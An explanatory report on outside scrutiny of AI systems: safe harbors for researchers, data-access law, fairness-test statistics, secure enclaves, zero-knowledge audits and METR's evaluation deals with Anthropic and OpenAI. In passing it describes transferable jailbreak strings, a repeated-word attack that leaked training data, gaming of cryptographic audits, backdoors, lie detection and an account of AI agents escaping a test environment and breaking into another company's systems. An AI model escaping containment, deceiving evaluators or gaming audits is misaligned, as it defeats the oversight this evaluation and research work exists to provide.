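The New York University researchers lost their accounts but were not sued, so a promise not to sue would not have helped them. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose two separate commitments for AI companies.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. It agrees to treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim and waive any terms of use that would prohibit the test. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will state that she acted in good faith. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it. A company cannot waive criminal law, so a researcher who gets an image model to produce illegal sexual material could still face prosecution.

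The technical safe harbor deals with account suspensions. The company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, to offer a fair appeal when it does, and to reinstate accounts it suspended for good-faith research. It also promises not to limit research merely because the results may hurt its interests.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to recognize genuine researchers. A university or nonprofit could approve projects, issue access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has already shared social media data with outside academics through the University of Michigan. Alternatively, researchers could register their names, affiliations, topics and timetable with the company before starting. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would check its activity against the registered plan, and an independent reviewer would hear any appeal, perhaps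 within 30 days.

In return, the researcher may test only the systems the company lists, and must avoid disrupting services or harming other users. She must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she comes across someone else's private data, she must stop, report it and delete her copies.

Few companies offered anything like this in early 2024. The survey found that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had a safe harbor of any kind:

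| Company | Protection for outside testing | Explains enforcement to the user | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at its discretion | No | No |
| Cohere | Allows stress tests if users report harmful output, but has no safe harbor | No | No |
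| Google | None | To some extent | No |
| Inflection | None | To some extent | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its policy in January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal. This is the clearest sign that the proposal changed a company's policy, although Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous.

### What has changed since 2024

A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Companies have since opened more programs for finding flaws, but some attach the restrictions that a safe harbor is meant to remove. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated its safeguards against biological misuse. It chose the participants and required an NDA covering their prompts, the model's answers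 and their findings. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but the NDA also covered failed attempts, which would help other researchers judge how strong the safeguards were.

Anthropic's disclosure policy is less restrictive. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic tells researchers not to disclose a vulnerability without notice from the company, but also says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But the policy defines good-faith research as a search for a reportable vulnerability, which fits research on password theft better than a study of whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice.

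*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group of researchers, covers the next stage, reporting the flaws that testers find. It proposes a standard form for AI flaws, so that a company can reproduce a problem and judge its urgency. It also proposes disclosure programs that cover more than security and include a legal safe harbor, and shared infrastructure for passing reports on to every organization affected. Software companies have such arrangements for security bugs, but AI companies mostly don't.

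The last proposal matters because models from different companies can share a weakness. In 2023 researchers found strings of odd characters that made openly available models answer harmful requests, and some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. A researcher who reports such a flaw to only one company leaves the others exposed. If she tells them all, they may have different rules about what she can publish and when.

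HackerOne (2026) tried to standardize those rules in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms and support researchers if others sue them over authorized work. HackerOne's guide covers tests of unintended outputs and attempts to bypass safeguards. It also states that companies should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and may not withdraw the protection retroactively. These two conditions address much of the criticism of Meta's and Anthropic's earlier policies.

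HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. Those that do can display a badge on their program page. The launch announcement did not name any adopters. It listed Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and General Motors among HackerOne's customers, but that doesn't mean they have accepted the AI terms. The framework also leaves each program's scope unchanged, so a company could display the badge without opening its most important model to testing.

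### A right to data in Europe

Unlike a safe harbor, the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data. Article 40 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide it for research on "systemic risks," such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

Since October 2025, researchers have been able to ask a national regulator for data that a platform does not publish. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can protect the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it has to propose another way of providing the data. The regulator then decides whether to change the request. Researchers, including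 those at nonprofits, can also access data that is already public on the platform.

The rule on public data conflicts with terms like those X used against CCDH. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One was obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly by forbidding them to scrape it.

Article 40 could help researchers study how a social network's algorithm spreads false medical claims. It covers an AI model only if the model is part of a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated, and its definition of systemic risk leaves out many ordinary errors. It does not entitle researchers to records from hospitals, banks or insurers.

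### Misuse, published flaws and user data

Companies worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbor depends on what people do, so anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses its protection. This reply is convincing for lawsuits, because a possible breach of contract claim is unlikely to deter a fraudster who already risks prison for using a chatbot to write scam messages.

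The technical safe harbor carries more risk. If a company leaves a suspicious account open while it checks the owner's story, an impostor may get dangerous instructions that nobody can take back. Registration reduces this risk because the company can suspend any flagged account that lacks an approved plan, and even a registered one if serious doubts remain. But independent journalists and researchers without a university affiliation may not qualify. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off needs more empirical study. A sensible compromise would give the legal protection to everyone who follows the rules and reserve exemptions from suspension for people whom an independent body has vetted.

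Published flaws can also help attackers, so software security researchers usually give a company 90 days to fix a bug before publishing the details. In 2023 researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

A company can often repair an ordinary bug completely, but after it blocks one jailbreak, a reworded version may still work. Ninety days may therefore be too short a wait before publishing the most dangerous methods. The researcher can still publish how often a safeguard failed and on what kinds of request, and leave out the working prompts. If the flaw is that a chatbot gives worse answers to questions written in dialect, an attacker has nothing to exploit, so there is little reason to delay publication.

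Companies also say that outside testing could make them lose control of their users' data. Facebook made this argument against the Ad Observatory, which collected ads from people who had agreed to share them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the code of the Ad Observatory's browser extension and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. Most chatbot tests raise even less concern, because the researcher sees only the answers to her own prompts. The repeated-word test, however, was meant to find out whether private information could leak. If the researchers had been required to stop at the first leaked address, they could not have measured the problem. The rules therefore need an exception for tests of privacy itself, with limits on how long researchers may keep the data.

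### What a safe harbor leaves closed

A safe harbor protects researchers who can already access the system from outside the company, but it doesn't oblige the company to hand over parameters, training data, incident logs or its own test results. The chatbot researcher can publish her count of abusive answers, but she can't make the company tell her whether it had found the same fault before release.

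The safe harbor also doesn't release anyone from an NDA. The waiver Longpre and colleagues drafted covers a company's terms of use and usage policies, but not agreements a person has signed separately. If a researcher tested an earlier version under an NDA and later finds the same flaw in the public one, the company could accuse her of using confidential information. She would want dated records showing that she found the flaw again using only her public account. Whistleblower immunity might cover a confidential report to an official, but not a published article.

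The main obstacle to testing most models in banks, insurance companies and hospitals is that the public can't query them. A patient can't enter different blood pressures into a hospital's sepsis model to see how the score changes, so a promise not to sue her for trying wouldn't help.

A loan applicant can get only the decision on her own application. A researcher who sends a bank hundreds of invented applications may be committing a crime, because US federal law forbids knowingly making false statements to influence a bank's decision on a loan. Neither the bank nor its software vendor can waive that law, but the bank could open a separate test version of its lending software that accepts fictitious applicants and makes no real loans.

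Car insurance is a partial exception, since many insurers quote prices online to anyone who fills in a form. Fabris and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, requested quotes from a comparison website for invented drivers who differed in only one respect at a time, so they didn't need the insurers' formulas or anyone's claims history. They found that a driver's birthplace and sex directly affected prices, although the rules prohibited this. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos would have paid €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. A safe harbor would help such a study, because websites often ban automated requests and can easily block them.

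Safe harbors could also protect researchers who test the chatbots that banks, insurers and hospitals offer to customers and patients. But HackerOne's framework applies only to systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. If a hospital's chatbot runs on another company's model, the hospital may be able to authorize tests of its own service but not attacks on the underlying model, so a researcher would need permission from both the hospital and that company.

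## Ways to examine a system without disclosing its secrets

If a bank gave an outside evaluator black-box access to a test version of its lending software, she could find out whether the model approves one group more often than another, provided she could send enough applications. This access would not reveal any code, parameters or customer records.

### How many queries a fairness test needs

If the model approves 60 percent of men and 55 percent of women, a small sample could easily miss the gap. The evaluator needs roughly this many applications from each group:

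n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5 percent (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does (the power). For rates of 0.60 and 0.55, n is 7.85 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,530 applications per group. Detecting a gap half as large, between 0.60 and 0.575, would take about 6,080 per group.

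A cap on queries can make this test unreliable. If the bank limits an evaluator to 400 queries, or 200 per group, she has only about a 17 percent chance of detecting the five-point gap. The bank could then cite her failure to find a gap as evidence of fairness.

The 60 and 55 percent are rates among real applicants, with their own incomes and debts. An evaluator who has to invent applicants also invents their incomes, so she could produce almost any gap. She can still send pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If switching the sex from male to female turned an approval into a refusal in 5 percent of all pairs, and never the reverse, about 160 pairs would be enough to show it. But this test would not detect a model that disadvantages women through another input, such as breaks in employment. Measuring that effect requires real records, which the bank has a duty to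 keep private. Even the bank may have too few records. If only 300 of 10,000 applicants belonged to the smaller group, the chance of detecting the gap would be about 40 percent.

### What deeper access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much evaluators gain from seeing inside a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many of the model's internal layers each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which stood in for computing power.

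| Audit task | Models audited | Gain from seeing more of the model | Gain from more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 1–3 percentage points | Error fell by 4–10 points with a moderately large auditor |
| Detect a company that returns its model's answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
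| Detect a language model's lies | Four models with 24–72 billion parameters | The first visible layer added 0.13 to AUROC, later ones 0.01 or less each | Going from 100 to 3,000 replies added 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them |

The result makes sense for the fairness task because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor needs only the outputs. A lender could therefore keep its code secret and still allow this kind of test, as long as it permitted enough queries.

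Outputs are much less useful if the company might be cheating. In the second task, the simulated company answered some queries with the model's decision on another, similar applicant. An auditor that saw only a yes or no did no better than chance, however many queries it made, because the decision alone doesn't show which application produced it.

In the lie detection task, auditors could partly make up for limited access by sending more queries. With 3,000 replies and no internal layers, they reached an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 replies and one layer. With 3,000 replies and one layer, they reached 0.98. However, with full access and the most data, their AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, so an evaluator with deep access could be confident in a wrong conclusion. For one of these kinds, seeing more layers lowered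 their score.

The first two experiments used models with only five inputs, far simpler than most credit models. Goyal and colleagues didn't test the value of documents or logs, and they point out that better audit methods might achieve more with the same resources.

### Four ways to give deeper access

An evaluator can examine more than a model's outputs without taking away a copy of the model. Companies can choose among four main designs for this access, which differ in what each side learns about the other.

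| Design | What the evaluator sees | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised inspection | Whatever the company agrees to show, possibly including code and internal documents | The questions and usually the tests |
| Research interface | Outputs and selected internal data | Every query, unless it keeps no logs |
| Secure enclave | The agreed results and the code that both sides approve | The same code, but not the test data |
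| Zero-knowledge proof | A score and proof that the model achieved it | Usually the test data |

In a supervised inspection, the company and the outside evaluators first agree on the questions and the material. The company screens the evaluators, gives them temporary accounts and seats them in a secure room, perhaps with an escort. They read documents or run tests on the company's machines, and leave without copies of anything sensitive. Courts use similar arrangements when an expert reads source code for a lawsuit.

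Inspection can go deeper than any of the other designs, but the company controls the scope. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Visits also take a lot of staff time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny needs simpler procedures and technical infrastructure that can serve many evaluators.

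With a *research interface*, often called structured access, the model stays on the company's servers, and vetted researchers get an account with more functions than customers have. A researcher sends a query or a piece of code, and the server runs it and returns the output along with permitted internal data.

Evaluators also benefit from seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. An evaluator can then read how often a model would answer "yes" to a question from a single run, instead of asking it many times and counting, so a cap on queries is less damaging. But researchers have used such probabilities to work out details of commercial models' internal structure, so a company has some reason to limit them.

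A hospital could offer the same kind of interface to its patients' records by running a researcher's code and returning only totals. The four health systems that tested Epic's revised sepsis model did something similar when they shared results but not records.

### Evaluators have secrets too

A company that hosts a research interface can record every test. This is the main concern of *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, by Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne. They define the problem with sets. Let P be the information that each side wants to keep private, and R the information that each side requires from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

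P(company) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(company) ≠ ∅

An evaluator testing a credit scoring model may need internal data that the vendor wants to hide. The vendor may want to watch her queries to be sure she isn't copying the model, but she wants to hide them so that the vendor can't prepare for the test.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognize the official test, and weakened the emission controls at other times. An AI company wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when evaluators are testing and it runs the system itself. It could give them a different version from the one customers use. A version number that reveals nothing about the model's design would make comparisons easier, but evaluators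 would still have to trust the company to apply it honestly.

Some companies promise certain customers that they will not keep any queries, but an evaluator can't easily verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, used only a "semi-private" set of questions on OpenAI's o3 model and held back their fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals for secure audits don't solve this problem, because they protect the company's model but assume that the company can see the whole audit.

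One reasonable objection to secret tests is that outsiders cannot check whether they are any good. Another is that a company that knows the method may be able to improve it. Anthropic wrote after one outside evaluation that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that companies could help by explaining more about the model instead of asking to see the test. An intermediary trusted by both sides could also watch the whole process, although companies might not want to give up that much control.

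### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer's processor that encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The model and the test can meet there without either side seeing the other's. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a procedure that uses PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined:

1. The company prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the test questions and the scoring code.
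2. After the enclave starts, it produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside it. Each side checks that this is the software they agreed on.
3. If their code has to fit together, the two sides exchange mock versions, such as a fake model and fake questions, to develop it.
4. Each side uploads its real material, then reviews and approves the code.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

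OpenMined first tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. An evaluator who wants to follow up a surprising answer with new code might have to go through that approval again. The pilot also let the outside researcher see the model's architecture, which a company would often want to hide.

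In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a company's proprietary model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with unreleased prompts. They could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the enclave ran on Google's own cloud. The evaluators' privacy therefore depended on the enclave keeping Google out.

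The Google pilot largely solves the problem Bucknall and colleagues described, at least for a fixed list of questions. But it used a small model that was more than a year old, so it is weaker evidence that the method works for the largest models. Trask and colleagues warn that a model spread over many processors could leak information through the timing of messages between the processors.

Mistakes in the surrounding software are a more immediate risk. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes 28 issues the firm found in an enclave system that handles users' data. Eight were serious enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy protections. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the software's fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used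 those settings to load harmful code while the fingerprint still looked correct. An evaluator therefore needs someone competent to check the whole system, which a small research group may not be able to afford. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Users of an enclave have to trust the hardware and whoever verifies its fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead to show that a statement about a model is true without revealing the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the example of an insurer whose secret model approves or denies claims. A sound audit would work like this:

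1. The insurer commits to its model by publishing c = Commit(h; r), where h is the model and r is a random number. Nobody can work out the model from c, and the insurer can't later pass off another model as the one behind c.
2. The auditor then chooses test claims with known correct answers and sends them to the insurer.
3. The insurer runs the model and produces a proof of the statement "I know an h and an r that produce c, and h gets at least 95 percent of these claims right."
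4. The auditor checks the proof using only c, the test claims and the stated score. An insurer whose model scored 90 percent would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passed.
5. When a customer later files a claim, the insurer sends the decision with a second proof, showing that the model behind c produced it.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the proof has to cover all of the model's calculations. A 2024 system called zkLLM could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, proving 1,000 runs one after another would take about ten days. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) produces proofs up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still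 describes such proofs as "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters.

Many models that banks and insurers use are far smaller than that. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system that proves a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints without revealing the tree or its training data. It also describes ZkAudit, in which a company commits to both its training data and its model, proves that one produced the other, and can then answer auditors' questions about either. Proving how a company trained a model is much harder than proving what the model output, because training takes far more computation.

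The method also doesn't necessarily hide everything. The design in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) keeps the weights secret, but the model's architecture and the test text are public.

### What a valid proof can miss

A proof can be mathematically valid even if the test was bad. Luck and colleagues showed how a company that knows the test data in advance can exploit this by building misleading training data and training its model on it in the normal way. In one experiment, such a model passed an audit that required 99 percent accuracy but got less than 30 percent right on new cases of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reveal the manipulation.

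Six of the nine published audit schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable, in some cases because their descriptions suggested using public test data. The cryptography was sound. The remedy is to use test cases independent of the model and its training data, and to withhold them until the company has committed to the model. An auditor can't safely reuse cases that the company has seen, which makes repeated audits expensive in fields like medicine, where every new test may need records from new patients with confirmed diagnoses.

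The answers an auditor treats as correct may also be wrong. Epic evaluated its first sepsis model against billing codes, which outside researchers considered too imprecise. Even a valid cryptographic proof of Epic's figures would have been just as misleading as the figures themselves.

Finally, a company could pass the audit with one model and make its decisions with another. The fifth step prevents this only if the company supplies a proof with every decision and someone checks it. An enclave can also help. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed test results in a public registry, so that users can verify they are dealing with the model that passed. Neither method can show whether an insurer's staff entered a patient's condition correctly.

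### Matching access to risk

A company could reasonably offer some of these kinds of access to many evaluators and others to only a few. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They combine these into three levels, partly to give meaning to an EU code's call for "appropriate" access:

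- AL1: queries and outputs, including from versions without safeguards, plus basic information. This may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2: word probabilities, the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data, and more detail about the company's tests. This suits a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.
- AL3: full access to the model's internal workings and comprehensive documents. This suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

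The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and the third allows more. Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access often can't replace another. A hidden "backdoor," which makes a model misbehave only when it receives a secret trigger, is very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. This is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that queries could make up for limited access when the evidence was already in the outputs.

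The levels describe what evaluators need. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, look at what companies risk by providing it. Their report for RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It rates each kind of access against several threats, including these:

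| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Seeing test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

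Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, while queries and test results carry the least risk overall. They present the ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Despite the "high" rating for queries, letting an evaluator try to bypass a model's safeguards adds little risk once the model is on public sale, because any customer can already try.

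Giving researchers copies of a model can lead to leaks. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A research interface would have prevented that kind of leak, because the researchers would never have had a copy.

For each threat, Hurel and colleagues suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls, such as accounts that expire automatically, security training and deadlines for reporting a breach. Some of these controls conflict with evaluators' need for privacy. If a company reviews the logs of every session to prevent theft, it also sees the test questions. An enclave or an independent reviewer could reduce this conflict, since either can enforce limits without showing the company the questions.

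### Objections these methods can and cannot answer

These methods greatly weaken a company's case for refusing an evaluation for fear that its weights or code might leak. A research interface keeps both on the company's servers, and an enclave can also protect the evaluator's questions. A hospital can use the same methods to let outsiders test a model on patient records without seeing them. Cost, staff time and doubts about new security software are still fair reasons to hesitate, especially for a small vendor.

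These methods don't help if the company objects to the finding itself. It can decline to take part or refuse to approve the evaluator's code. It can also insist on being the only one to receive the results, since an enclave releases them only to people both sides have authorized. It is best to settle who receives the results before anyone knows them. If the company approves a rule that sends them straight to the evaluator or to a public registry, it can't withhold bad ones later.

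A contract can prevent publication of a test's results even if the test exposes no confidential information. A bank could check a FICO score's error rates inside an enclave without exposing any borrower's record or any of Fair Isaac's code. But under the terms described earlier, the bank would need Fair Isaac's written consent to publish the error rates.

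## What evaluators of frontier models may see and publish

The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also use contracts to control what evaluators publish. In 2025 OpenAI could block publication of an outside report on its newest model. By November 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had given outside teams access to internal data and accepted that they could publish unfavorable findings. But Anthropic could still remove the evidence behind a finding, and OpenAI could ask for its removal.

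Many of these agreements involve METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause serious harm by acting on their own. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments.

### From approval to redaction

In August 2025 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI gave METR access to the model about four weeks before release, let METR read its reasoning traces (the notes a model writes while working on a problem) and answered a checklist of questions about its training. METR worked under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this and noted that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. The report concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the catastrophic risks METR had examined, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have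 approved a less favorable one.

Anthropic and METR tried a different arrangement that October. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it asked METR to review one of these reports. METR saw the drafts with and without redactions, obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026 METR again received an unredacted report, on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and commented on what the public version left out. Readers of these reviews couldn't see the missing passages, but they could read METR's opinion of what was left out.

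This kind of check works only if the company marks what it removes, so a company can avoid it by leaving sensitive material out of the report from the start. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the company did not publish, but it contained no redactions for METR to assess. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not consider whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

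METR was free to criticize Anthropic's report. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

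Also in May, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, the result of a pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The report assessed the risk that people could lose control of these companies' models. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, worked on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements.

In September the chief executives of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access." A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, including Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users.

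| Arrangement | Access | Team and duration | Veto over the report | Redaction right | May the evaluator describe the redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | The model before release, its reasoning traces, answers about training | About four weeks before release | Yes, OpenAI had to approve it | Covered by the approval right | Only with the same approval |
| METR's research speed assessment at Anthropic, 2026 | Internal data on training, computing power and staff; about 15 interviews | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people, for 11 weeks | None over the main conclusions | Any non-public information | Yes, including whether findings depended on them |
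| METR embedded at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six people | None over findings | Predefined categories; Anthropic decides what falls in them | METR's published approach includes this right |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff | Six people, four months | None merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence | Yes, including the effect on its conclusions |

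METR's research speed assessment began in August, before Anthropic announced the embedded team. The two redaction rights differ as written. A right to remove any non-public information covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. A right to remove only predefined categories of information should be narrower, but that depends on how broadly Anthropic defines and applies them.

By the parties' own accounts, these rights are not a veto, though press coverage can make them sound like one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic can require redactions of "certain sensitive findings," but adds that Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR finds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) commits to letting METR publish its results, and METR reports that it could share its main conclusions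 freely. However, Anthropic has almost complete control over the evidence, because METR cannot overrule its decision that a figure is confidential.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

The new terms had their first major test on November 5, 2026, when METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters because a company that uses its models to help build better ones might improve them faster than anyone can check their safety.

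*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and took no payment from the company, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented." The access included measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used at each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

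METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that most of the METR staff involved made this judgment.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

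Acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR estimated that progress accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scores that rose by 10 points a year in the first period and 19 in the second would give that ratio. At the faster pace, progress that used to take 12 months takes about 6.3 months, or between 4.3 and 8 months across the confidence interval.

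Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The best models also answer nearly everything correctly on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

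METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

### What Anthropic removed

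Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this in its first paragraph and gives Anthropic's reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR then listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

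A reader can therefore examine the estimate of 1.9 but has much less evidence for assessing the 80 percent figure. The index scores show that something changed in late 2025 but not why, and most of the evidence about causes is probably in the redacted material.

METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine them. Another competent team might have read the same figures differently. This ambiguity makes the redactions matter more, because readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR acknowledged that this was more trust than would be ideal.

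Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, especially for this subject, because others could use evidence about what speeds up AI research to speed it up themselves. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing a list of Anthropic's bottlenecks and how it overcame them could increase the danger. The argument is weaker for a single summary figure, such as the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, because a competitor could not copy a method from it, though a surprisingly high figure might persuade competitors to invest more in the same direction.

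This information is also commercially valuable, so a company that cared only about profit would make many of the same redactions. Anthropic acknowledges in its October announcement that it withholds some material as "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information," and some because criminals could use it. Outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular gap in the November report.

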